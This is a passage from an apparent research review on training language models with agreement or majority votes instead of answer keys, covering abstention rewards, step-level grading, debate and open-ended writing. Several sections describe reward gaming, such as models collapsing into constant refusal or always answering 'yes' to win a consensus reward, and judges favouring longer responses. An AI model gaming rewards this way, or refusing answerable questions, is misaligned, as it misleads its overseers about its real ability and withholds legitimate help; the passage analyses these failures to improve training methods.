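Yes/no questions are the least favourable setting for detecting errors by vote, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable setting for a vote. Every wrong answer to a yes/no question is the same, so errors can't be spread across different answers, and by the $1/L$ threshold even a unanimous vote can't certify an answer. Their result shows that voting fails on yes/no questions, but not that it fails on questions like "In what year was this person born?"

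HLE was also a biased test because its creators kept only questions that leading models had failed. If several models fail a yes/no question, they must have given the same wrong answer, so this filter favoured shared errors. The creators used different models from the five in the poll, so the low scores still show that such errors carry over between models. The scores don't show how common shared errors are on ordinary factual questions.

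Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' explanation for mathematics is the weakest part of their argument. They write that voting works there because verifiers can remove wrong answers, not because agreement is a sign of truth. But self-consistency and TTRL both raised accuracy in mathematics without a verifier. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) also trains on majority answers without one, on the grounds that answers with more support are more likely to be correct. The paper's own data support this: on the MATH benchmark, the most common answer was wrong on only 4% to 26% of problems, depending on the model. A better explanation for why voting works in mathematics but not for factual claims is that mathematics problems usually have many possible wrong answers and models are often right about them.

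The paper appeared at the ICML 2026 conference under a new title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. According to its more moderate summary there, agreement does not prove that an answer is true, but it may be a useful warning sign that a question needs further checking.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* benchmark avoids some of these problems because its 305 multiple-choice questions have four options each and weren't chosen to be hard for models. Even so, the 15-model vote scored only 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

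The paper concludes that voting doesn't help, but whether it helps depends on what it is compared with. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. The vote would therefore be a better choice than a model picked at random for someone with no labels and no other way to tell which model is best. But if someone already knows that one model is much stronger, adding the other 14 makes the answers worse.

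The paper also argues that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A correct answer that only a few models gave may be a lucky guess, so the gap between 84.3% and 98.4% overstates how much knowledge was lost in the vote.

The hardest questions show several reasons why models fail on the same questions. One concerned a 2024 court ruling that, according to the paper, was too recent for the models' training data. Others referred to a document that the models had not received, or had "none of the above" or "both" as the correct option. One had a faulty option that gave the same figure as both "thirty percent" and "10%". Agreement alone does not show whether the models lack the same knowledge or the question is flawed.

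The multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence of how accurate the models are in free text. When the same models wrote their own answers to other legal questions, none scored above 0.451 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the laws and rulings they cited were the right ones.

Labels can make a panel's answers more useful. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a small model to predict which of three language models was right, using the similarity of their answers and other clues. Its choices beat the majority vote by 8.1 points and the best single model by 4.6, so the majority vote was again worse than the best model. These figures need some caution because Kallem reports using 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions that has only 817. The method in *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* instead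 jointly estimates which answers are true and how reliable each model is, then withholds answers that are probably false.

### Rewarding agreement or teaching abstention

A training program can use the same vote to reward the majority answer or to teach the model to say "I'm not sure" when its samples disagree. The second use doesn't require the program to assume that a narrow majority is right.

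Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, with several samples for each. On 60 of them the samples mostly agree, and the majority answer is right 54 times. On the other 40 the samples scatter, and the majority answer is right only ten times. Rewarding every majority answer would train the model on 36 wrong labels. Teaching it to abstain on the 40 scattered questions would remove 30 wrong answers and ten right ones. Abstention would keep training from making the model confident in those 30 wrong answers, but neither method would correct the six misconceptions, where the samples mostly agree on a wrong answer.

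*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) applies this idea in reinforcement learning. It groups a question's rollouts by meaning and uses the groups to estimate the model's confidence in each answer. That confidence determines the reward for answering or abstaining. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence score to each claim in a response, so that a program can remove the doubtful ones before a reader sees the response.

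*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measures confidence by the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, so it doesn't need repeated samples. It takes this measurement once, before training, then fine-tunes the model to answer "I'm not sure" to low-confidence questions and to keep its own answer on the rest. Because the scores don't change during training, the model can't raise its own confidence from one round to the next, as it can in TTRL. Fine-tuning on the answers it keeps may still reinforce confident mistakes.

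The reward for abstaining has to be set carefully. One of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, called KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

on average, which is more than 1 only if $p$ is above two thirds. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on just 18% of the questions it attempted, so this part of the reward would favour refusing almost all of them. In the reproduction, some KnowRL runs did collapse into constant refusal. These runs either used the learning rate in the published code or skipped an initial round of supervised training.

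KnowRL uses true answers for its reward. Replacing them with a vote would create another problem, because a model that answered "I'm not sure" to every question would earn the maximum reward when all its samples agreed, unless refusals were left out of the vote. A separate method, also named *KnowRL* (2025), has a similar weakness. It prompts a model several times to judge whether it can do a task and rewards the share of judgments that match the majority. A model that always answers yes earns the maximum, whether or not it can do the task.

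A model that declines more questions can become more accurate on those it attempts without answering any more questions correctly. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, a method called FLAME raised accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the model declined 85.1% of the questions, up from 81.2%, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

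## Can agreement supervise the steps of a reasoning chain?

Agreement can supervise reasoning steps if models vote on whether each step is correct. Agreement on the final answer is not enough, because a chain of wrong steps can still end in the right answer. Most methods that apply agreement to steps or whole solutions base the reward on the final answer, and few of their evaluations check the steps.

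### Two errors that cancel

Suppose Gina reads pages 21 to 40 of a book on Monday and pages 41 to 55 on Tuesday. How many more pages did she read on Monday? She read 20 pages and then 15, so the answer is 5. A model that forgets to count the first page of each range gets the same answer:

1. On Monday she read 40 − 21 = 19 pages.
2. On Tuesday she read 55 − 41 = 14 pages.
3. The difference is 19 − 14 = 5 pages.

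The first two steps are wrong, but their errors cancel in the third. If the question had asked for the total, the same mistake would have given 33 instead of 35.

An answer-level reward reinforces both errors. Suppose that four of eight rollouts count correctly and answer 5, two make both mistakes and also answer 5, and two count correctly but get the last subtraction wrong and answer 4. The majority answer is 5, so GRPO gives every token in the six rollouts with that answer an advantage of +0.58. This makes "40 − 21 = 19" more likely, along with the correct steps. Every token in the other two rollouts gets −1.73, including their correct page counts.

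An answer key would produce the same rewards here, so the problem isn't specific to voting. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check each step of solutions that reached correct answers. They counted a solution as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, misused a rule, miscalculated or misunderstood the problem. Both general and mathematics-trained models produced false positives, on problems ranging from school competitions to olympiads. GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at finding them.

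### Does more sampling improve the reasoning?

Taking more samples makes a vote more accurate, but it doesn't change how the model writes each solution. A flawed solution that reaches the right answer counts as much as a sound one. Wang and colleagues found that these false positives persisted when they drew more samples and chose among them with a weighted vote or a reward model. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among all the samples was the measure most susceptible to false positives, because one lucky solution is enough to count a problem as solved.

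In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested four frontier models of the time. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Mehta sampled one, five or 20 solutions to each of 100 GSM8K problems, then asked the model for the answer without reasoning. Mehta counted a solution as faithful if its answer differed from this direct answer, assuming that the reasoning must then have affected the result. The table shows the accuracy of the vote in percent, followed by the share of faithful solutions.

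| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0 / 0.54 | 90.0 / 0.51 | 86.0 / 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0 / 0.27 | 74.3 / 0.89 | 74.3 / 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0 / 0.44 | 99.0 / 0.48 | 98.0 / 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 / 0.26 | 86.0 / 0.21 | 83.0 / 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude overthinks easy problems when it generates several solutions. The data don't support this well. The model writes each solution separately and in the same way however many there are, and the faithfulness score is an average over these solutions, so its expected value should be the same in all three columns. Claude's jump from 0.27 to 0.89 must have another cause, such as a change in how the model or the answer-reading program handled the direct question.

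The accuracies also look too low. Liu's panel of four models reached 97.3% on the full GSM8K test set, so 78% for GPT-5.2 suggests that some responses hit the 1,024-token limit or that the program misread their answers. Claude's 74.3% isn't a possible score on 100 problems, so some problems must be missing from the count.

Even without these faults, the probe would not measure whether the steps are right. A model scores 0 if it solves an easy problem correctly both with and without reasoning, and 1 if its reasoning changes a correct direct answer to a wrong one. DeepSeek's solutions were almost always right, so its score of 0.44 mostly reflects how often it failed without reasoning.

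### Why steps are hard to compare

Two valid solutions may have no steps in common. One solution to Gina's problem never counts either day's pages. It pairs pages 21–35 with pages 41–55, leaving five pages, 36–40. These steps are correct, but they would get no support in a vote on intermediate numbers. If most of the other solutions miscounted, 19 and 14 would win the vote.

Steps are easier to compare when every solution has to calculate the same quantity. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier rule that accepts a step if its number matches a step in any reference solution. On 160 GSM8K steps they had labelled by hand, the rule labelled 75.0% correctly. Asking a language model whether the step followed from a reference step did about as well, at 75.6%.

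Both rules start from reference solutions. Without an answer key, a program could use the rollouts that reached the majority answer as references. In Gina's case, these include the two flawed rollouts, so every wrong step would match a reference.

### Judging a step by where it leads

*Math-Shepherd* avoids comparing steps by asking how useful each one is. A model reads the solution up to step $s_i$ and writes $N$ different continuations, which end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The step's value is the share that reach the true answer $a^*$:

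$$v(s_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

A simpler version labels the step good if at least one continuation reaches $a^*$. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model, this label matched the hand labels on 86% of the 160 steps. Accuracy fell as $N$ grew, because a model sometimes recovers from a mistake and more continuations give it more chances to do so. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the step is labeled good 34% of the time with four continuations and 81% with 16.

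Wang, Li and colleagues used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Training Mistral-7B with these scores as rewards raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Rewards from a model that scored only whole solutions gave 81.8% and 31.3%. These accuracies are for final answers, so the direct evidence that the step labels are correct comes from the 160 hand-labelled steps.

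To do this without labels, a program could replace $a^*$ with the majority answer $\hat{a}$. The values stay the same if the vote is right, but can be reversed if it is wrong. Suppose the question asks for Gina's total and most rollouts answer 33. Continuations from "40 − 21 = 19" will often reach 33, so the wrong step gets a high value. Continuations from the correct count of 20 will usually end elsewhere, so the correct step gets a low value.

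Even when the majority answer is correct, a wrong step can look useful if the model tends to make a second mistake that cancels it. For example, when the question asks for the difference, a model that has written 19 for Monday may well write 14 for Tuesday and still reach the correct answer, 5.

*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) uses continuations differently, to train models that read images. The method cuts a response short, resamples the rest, including with an altered image, and rewards agreement among the resulting answers. This can detect a chain whose answer is a guess unrelated to its earlier steps, but it is less likely to detect a misconception, because a misconception can lead to the same answer every time.

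### Voting on whether each step is correct

A more direct approach is to show several graders the same written solution and have them vote on each step. There is then no need to match steps from different solutions. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, did this without true answers:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems.
2. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, checks each solution 16 times and marks every step correct or incorrect.
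3. A majority vote decides the label of each step.
4. The program picks one of the 16 checks that matches the majority on every step and uses it as a training example.
5. A 14-billion-parameter model trains on about 63,000 such examples to become a process reward model.

They evaluated the result on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if any. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on solutions with a wrong step and its accuracy on solutions without one. The last column is for a version that also explains its verdicts.

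| Source of the training labels | Verdicts only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Checks with the true answer shown | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

This is good evidence that agreement can supervise steps, because the test compares the grader with human labels for steps. But most of the gain came from voting itself. Voting on each step instead of the whole solution added only 0.9 and 0.7 points. The comparison with true answers also gives voting an advantage if, as the description suggests, the checker saw the answer but made only one check. A vote among 16 checks that all had the true answer might have done better.

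A yes/no vote has only one wrong answer, so graders that are wrong always agree with each other. Here, all 16 verdicts also come from one model. If that model tends to accept "40 − 21 = 19" as a page count, more checks will only make the wrong label more certain.

A separate grader is probably safer than having a model grade itself. When Liu had Qwen3-235B score 12 of its own solutions to each problem, the top-scoring solution was correct on 26.3% of GPQA questions, compared with 33.3% for the model's majority vote. CoVerRL, by Pan and colleagues, trains one model to both solve problems and grade solutions, but the model grades whole solutions instead of labelling steps.

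Rahman and colleagues then used their grader as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The version with explanations raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on true answers and 34.5% for the starting model. The version without explanations reached only 44.1% despite scoring higher on ProcessBench, so better step grading didn't lead to better training here. The lead over true answers is uncertain, since on each of the two AIME tests it amounts to one problem out of 30.

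In these runs, the reward was the grader's overall verdict on the solution, so individual steps still didn't get their own rewards. To prevent gaming of the grader, a solution received no reward unless it gave exactly one final answer and stopped there. Rahman and colleagues also describe a rule that would handle Gina's case properly. It removes positive advantages from steps marked wrong and negative advantages from steps marked correct. With accurate marks, "40 − 21 = 19" would not be reinforced by a correct final answer, and the correct page counts in the two rollouts that went wrong at the end would not be penalized.

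### Step confidence and reworded questions

SCOPE, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses steps to decide how much each rollout's vote should count. For each token, it takes the $k$ most probable options and calculates

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(j).$$

A token's confidence score is large when one option for that token has nearly all the probability. SCOPE averages this score over the tokens in each step, then over the steps, and multiplies the rollout's vote by the result. A confident minority of rollouts can therefore outvote a less confident majority.

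SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups. For each subgroup, it draws a random sample from all the rollouts and takes a weighted vote, so different subgroups can earn rewards for different answers. The size of the subgroups balances agreement within them against variety between them.

For each of four models, SCOPE's average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than TTRL's. Qwen3-8B averaged 62.2% with SCOPE and 58.2% with TTRL. Confidence weighting alone helped little. With a single weighted vote and no subgroups, Qwen3-8B scored 47.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.1% for TTRL and 52.7% for the full method. On AIME 2025, the weighted vote did slightly worse than TTRL.

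The evaluation covers final answers and pseudo-labels, whose accuracy rose from 25.4% to 30.7% for a small model. It doesn't test whether confident steps are correct, and a model that always miscounts pages may be completely confident when it does so. The paper says SCOPE finds errors where they occur, but the averaging gives each rollout a single weight, and GRPO still rewards or penalizes all its steps together.

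*CPC-GRPO* (Kim and Kang, 2026) scores the whole text of a response without extracting an answer. The model responds to several paraphrases of a prompt, and the method then calculates the probability the model assigns to each response given the other paraphrases. To do this, it feeds the model the existing text token by token instead of generating new text. Responses that remain probable under different wordings of the prompt earn a higher reward. Scoring only the beginning of each response reduces the compute needed.

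Kim and Kang report strong gains for two small models on RobustAlpacaEval, which tests responses to reworded instructions. On science questions, algebra and programming, the average score matched or beat that of other methods that don't use answer keys. These benchmarks don't grade reasoning steps. The reward can penalize a response that depends on how a question happens to be worded, but rewording Gina's question would not make a habitual counting mistake less likely.

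### Learning from the majority side of a debate

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) uses whole solutions from a debate as training data. In its method, MACA, three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The majority answer from the second round becomes the pseudo-label. The model is then trained to prefer solutions that reached this answer over those that didn't, using DPO or KTO, a similar method that doesn't need pairs.

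They compared debate labels with labels from the first round, before the copies had read anything. The table shows the change in single-response accuracy on MATH and then GSM8K, in percentage points.

| Model | First-round vote, GRPO | First-round vote, DPO | Debate vote, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2B | +18.0 / +24.5 | +2.3 / +15.9 | +16.7 / +23.8 |
| Llama, 3B | +5.3 / −22.3 | +3.4 / +1.6 | +12.5 / +3.7 |
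| Phi, 4B | +6.1 / +4.8 | +0.1 / +5.9 | +6.9 / +7.3 |
| Llama, 8B | +7.5 / −13.5 | +3.7 / +12.9 | +17.1 / +18.2 |

With DPO, the debate version did better in all eight cases, by 1.4 to 14.4 points. That version also included the other copies' reasoning in the training prompts, so better labels may not explain the whole difference. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO, final debate accuracy was 44.8% on MATH and 84.2% on GSM8K with debate labels, compared with 48.6% and 83.2% with true labels.

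Much of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer. Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens and ran the models at reduced numerical precision to save memory. Before training, the two smallest models scored 0.5% and 0.7% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must usually have failed to produce a readable answer. After training, they scored at most 16.8% and 11.4%, still worse than guessing. However, Samanta and colleagues report that the gains on their main benchmarks persisted without the token limit.

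Training on preferences between whole solutions doesn't identify which steps were good. DPO would favour a solution that miscounted 19 and 14 but still reached 5 over one that correctly counted 20 and 15 but made a mistake at the end. Samanta and colleagues list the lack of direct supervision for intermediate steps as a limitation, and they measure final answers and agreement.

### Does reading each other's reasoning spoil the vote?

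Models that have read each other's work no longer give independent answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose three models each have a 70% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, independently of the others. They all agree 37% of the time, and when they do, they are right 93% of the time. If two of them instead copy the first one's answer, all three always agree but are right only 70% of the time. Liu therefore keeps the panel members from seeing each other's solutions.

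*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) found that showing models how others answered can make a shared mistake unanimous. Models answered multiple-choice questions, saw how many others had chosen each option, and could then change their answers. Groups that started mostly wrong reached a correct consensus at most 36% of the time, compared with at least 71% for groups that started mostly right. Increasing the group size from six models to 24 didn't help, and groups of different models did worse than their best member.

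Debate shows models the argument behind each answer, which Hu's experiment deliberately left out. A model that has written 19 for Monday may correct itself when it reads a solution that counts both page 21 and page 40. This is the best reply to the objection, and MACA's advantage over first-round labels supports it. Before any training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 57.9% on GSM8K with a single response and 74.0% with the final vote after debate, though some of that gain would have come from voting alone. On MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower with debate (21.6%) than with single responses (23.9%).

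Agreement on an answer after a debate also doesn't mean that the models agree on the reasoning. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that, on medical questions, debate reduced detectable contradictions between models but made their reasoning less similar. This may be harmless, since valid solutions can take different routes, but it means that a shared answer can't replace a check of the steps. *JURY-RL* requires a formal proof of the voted answer before giving a positive reward, but even that proof doesn't establish that the model's original steps were sound.

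A training program can record the answers both before and after the debate. The first answers better measure independent support, while the later ones may be more accurate. If a narrow first-round split becomes unanimous after one exchange, the program should not count this as three independent votes.

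## What does agreement measure where there is no answer to check?

When a question has no answer to check, agreement shows only what the models have in common, which may be a habit, a taste or a convention. It can be evidence of truth only if a true answer exists. Training on agreement has still improved translations, summaries and general writing by automatic measures, though the measure is often another model's preference. It can also make a model's responses more alike.

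### Four kinds of question without an answer key

A question can lack an answer key for four different reasons:

- It is a matter of taste, such as which of two metaphors about time is better.
- The answer depends on whose values count, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Facts about pollution and trade matter here, but they don't settle how much weight each group's interests deserve.
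- The question leaves out something needed to answer it. "How long does it take to get to Paris?" has no answer until someone says where the trip starts and how the traveller is going.
- A correct answer exists, but nobody can know it yet. Forecasts are like this, and so are research questions beyond the reach of experts.

Among questions with no answer to check, only those about unknown facts have a true answer that agreement could point to. If a question leaves something out, models that agree have filled the gap in the same way, just as programs can agree because they implement the same interpretation of an ambiguous specification. On a question of values, agreement between models doesn't show what the people affected want, and those people may not agree either. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human judgments on each of many responses to open-ended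 requests, and people often disagreed about which of two responses was better. Automatic judges' scores also matched human ratings less closely where people's preferences differed. A majority label hides such disagreement because it is the same for a vote of 13 to 12 as for a vote of 25 to 0.

### Agreement on random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, whose polling study found little benefit from voting on factual questions, also tested whether models agree when there is no correct answer. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each with a string of 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement between pairs of models using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

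Several pairs of models agreed more often than chance predicts, with kappa values as high as 0.35. If two models each choose every letter equally often, they match on 25% of prompts by chance, and a kappa of 0.35 means they match on about 51%. The pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1, so more random sampling did not remove it.

Kappa corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for B would not raise it. The models must have responded to the strings themselves in similar ways. They may, for example, have tended to choose a letter that appeared in the string, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

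Consensus-based training on these prompts would raise agreement even though there is nothing to learn. The experiment shows that such habits alone can produce substantial agreement, but not how much of the agreement on real questions comes from them.

### Forecasts

To test questions with a true but unknown answer, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five models 100 yes/no forecasting questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended. Single samples were right 49.3% to 52.6% of the time, and majority votes 45.4% to 53.8%. Across the five voting rules, accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 55.2%, and every 95% confidence interval included 50%.

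The models' forecasts were no more accurate than coin tosses, but they were stable. A model's majority answer changed between the two sampling temperatures in only 3.8% of cases.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call this their clearest negative test, because voting should succeed here if it can bring out hidden expertise. But the single samples did no better than chance, and under Condorcet's theorem, a jury whose members are each right half the time is also right half the time, however large it is. The test therefore shows that voting doesn't create forecasting skill, but not whether it would help models that already forecast somewhat better than chance. With only 100 questions, the test would probably have missed a gain of a few points.

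Forecasts also have a practical advantage over other unverifiable questions because their correct labels eventually become available. Developers can wait for the outcome, or use events that happened too recently to be in the model's training data. Research questions rarely have a set date by which someone will know the answer.

### Do different models write the same things?

To study open-ended writing, Jiang, Chai and colleagues took 100 requests from real conversations with chatbots and sampled 50 responses to each from 25 models. They converted every response to a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to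 0.82.

Some responses were identical. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores make the problem look worse than it is. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1, are a poor baseline. The paper instead compares responses that answer the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two models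 may therefore mean little more than that they answered the same request.

Some of the similarity is real, though. Pairs of responses in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label what each response to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to. It was a river in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of a set of responses from the original project. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so models probably repeat themselves less on most others. Neither study collected human responses to the same requests, so it is unclear how much more varied those would be.

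### What rewarding similarity does to variety

Suppose eight of ten rollouts compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a sculptor. If a majority vote on the central image sets the reward, GRPO gives each river metaphor an advantage of +0.5 and each of the other two −2. Repeated updates would make nearly every metaphor a river. This convergence is useful in mathematics when the majority is right, but the thief and the sculptor were not mistakes, so training would remove good responses without making the rest more accurate.

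A second model would offer little protection, because its majority answer would probably be a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably makes responses more varied, and they argue this can work because the alternatives already appear under the ordinary prompt. If training made those alternatives very rare, changing the prompt might add less variety.

### Semantic voting as a reward

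Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, trained models to write responses that resemble their other responses. Launer and colleagues had tested this kind of score as a way to choose programs. For each request, the training method has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses, and a small separate model converts each one to a vector.
2. A clustering program groups similar responses and keeps only the largest group, $C$.
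3. Each remaining response gets a score based on its similarity to the others.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair for DPO.

If $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the vector for response $j$, its score is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k \in C,\, k \ne j} \cos(\mathbf{e}_j, \mathbf{e}_k).$$

They tested six small models on translation into English and on summarization, and nearly every score improved. One measure was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's BLEU score rose from 16.4 to 20.2 on German and from 23.7 to 25.5 on Spanish, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rose by less than a point in all four languages. Some of Qwen's gain may come from finishing more responses within the length limit. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored below the 3-billion-parameter version on three of the four languages,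 and its reasoning tended to run long.

Translation is also only partly open-ended, because a sentence has many good translations but can still be translated wrongly. A response that drops half of the sentence, or leaves it in German, will usually differ from the others and get a low score. Similarity can therefore detect errors in translation, but not when someone asks for an original metaphor.

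Even for translation, the score is a weak guide to quality. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared its rankings with those of MetricX, a model trained to rate translations. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.10 and 0.24, so the two rankings put about 55% to 62% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Training uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, whose order is probably more reliable.

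As a control, they reversed the pairs and trained the models to prefer the least typical responses. This made the models worse than before training in nearly all cases, which is good evidence that typical translations and summaries are better than unusual ones. Training on pairs in random order would show more directly how much of the original gain came from the vote.

The method also made responses less varied. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the spread of the response vectors fell by 11% to 21% on the six datasets, although the range of vocabulary barely changed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recommend a higher sampling temperature for users who want variety. The loss would matter to someone who wants ideas for a story, though perhaps not to someone who needs one good translation.

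### Rewarding consistent preferences

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model vote on the quality of its own responses instead of rewarding similar text. For each prompt, the model writes four responses and compares them in pairs. It judges each pair four times, swapping the order of the two responses in half of the judgments. A response's reward is roughly the share of its comparisons that it wins, so a response that wins nine of its 12 comparisons gets a reward of about 0.75.

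The model also earns rewards as a judge. A verdict gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four responses and −1 if it contradicts the ranking. If the model prefers response A to response B in three of four judgments, and A ranks higher overall, training reinforces those three verdicts and discourages the fourth. The judge therefore learns from its own consensus, much as a model does in TTRL.

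This training raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.4% to 59.9%. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare a model's responses to general requests with those of a reference model, and this version of the score corrects for response length. When GPT-4o compared summaries and stories from before and after training, the trained model's win rate was 62.8% for summaries and 61.5% for stories.

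These results show that other models prefer the new responses, not that readers do. Ou and colleagues checked the summary results with a second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and got similar verdicts. But both judges are OpenAI models and may agree because they share preferences. GPT-4o's judgments of fiction are also questionable, since it gave the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's stories a win rate of 81.3% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

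The GPT-4o win rates also do not correct for length, which is a problem because the trained model's stories were about 21% longer than before and its summaries about 12% longer. The AlpacaEval gain is more convincing in this respect, because the responses there became slightly shorter.

Consistency also can't reveal a bias that the judge applies every time, such as always preferring the longer response. To counter length bias, SERL ignores comparisons between responses of very different lengths and gives shorter winners a larger reward. Without this rule, the average summary soon grew to over 1,000 tokens, instead of about 600. When Ou and colleagues stopped swapping the order of the responses, the judge came to prefer whichever one it read second. They could correct for length and order because researchers already knew about those biases, but a bias that nobody has identified would remain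 in the reward.

### When agreement is the goal

In some tasks, the user wants agreement itself. If several AI agents exchange dates, they can write either the day or the month first, as long as they all do the same. A reward for matching the majority then measures success directly. The same is true when agents have to choose names for shared files or a common unit of measurement.

The agreement has to include everyone who relies on the convention, though. If every agent writes 3 April as 03/04, an American will still read it as 4 March.

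Agents can also discuss a convention before they choose it, but discussion is riskier when the question is factual. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) simulated populations of agents based on the measured behaviour of eight models. For four of the models, discussion led the agents to believe false claims confidently.

### Labels that predict each other

An ordinary vote compares several answers to the same question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for labels that fit together across many questions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each claim in a set a label of true or false. It then measures how well a pretrained model, which has had no further training as an assistant, can predict each label from all the others. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, this mutual predictability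 is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\bigr).$$

Labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same, so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. The full score is $U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$, where $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictory pairs and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

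Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The labels false, true, false, true contain no contradiction and follow a single idea, so they score well. The labels true, false, false, true don't contradict each other either, but they are harder to predict because they mark cheating as wrong and lying as acceptable. The labels true, false, true, false also follow a single idea, the exact opposite of the intended one, and score lower only because the pretrained model already associates the word "harmless" with honesty and correct code.

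ICM can't try every combination of labels, so it searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly labels or relabels a claim and fixes any contradiction this causes. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps the search escape a bad start.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table shows how accurately the models judged whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true, which of two assistant responses in the Alpaca dataset was better, and which of two blog posts a man had written.

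| Task | ICM labels | Majority of ten GPT-4o answers | Dataset labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca responses | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
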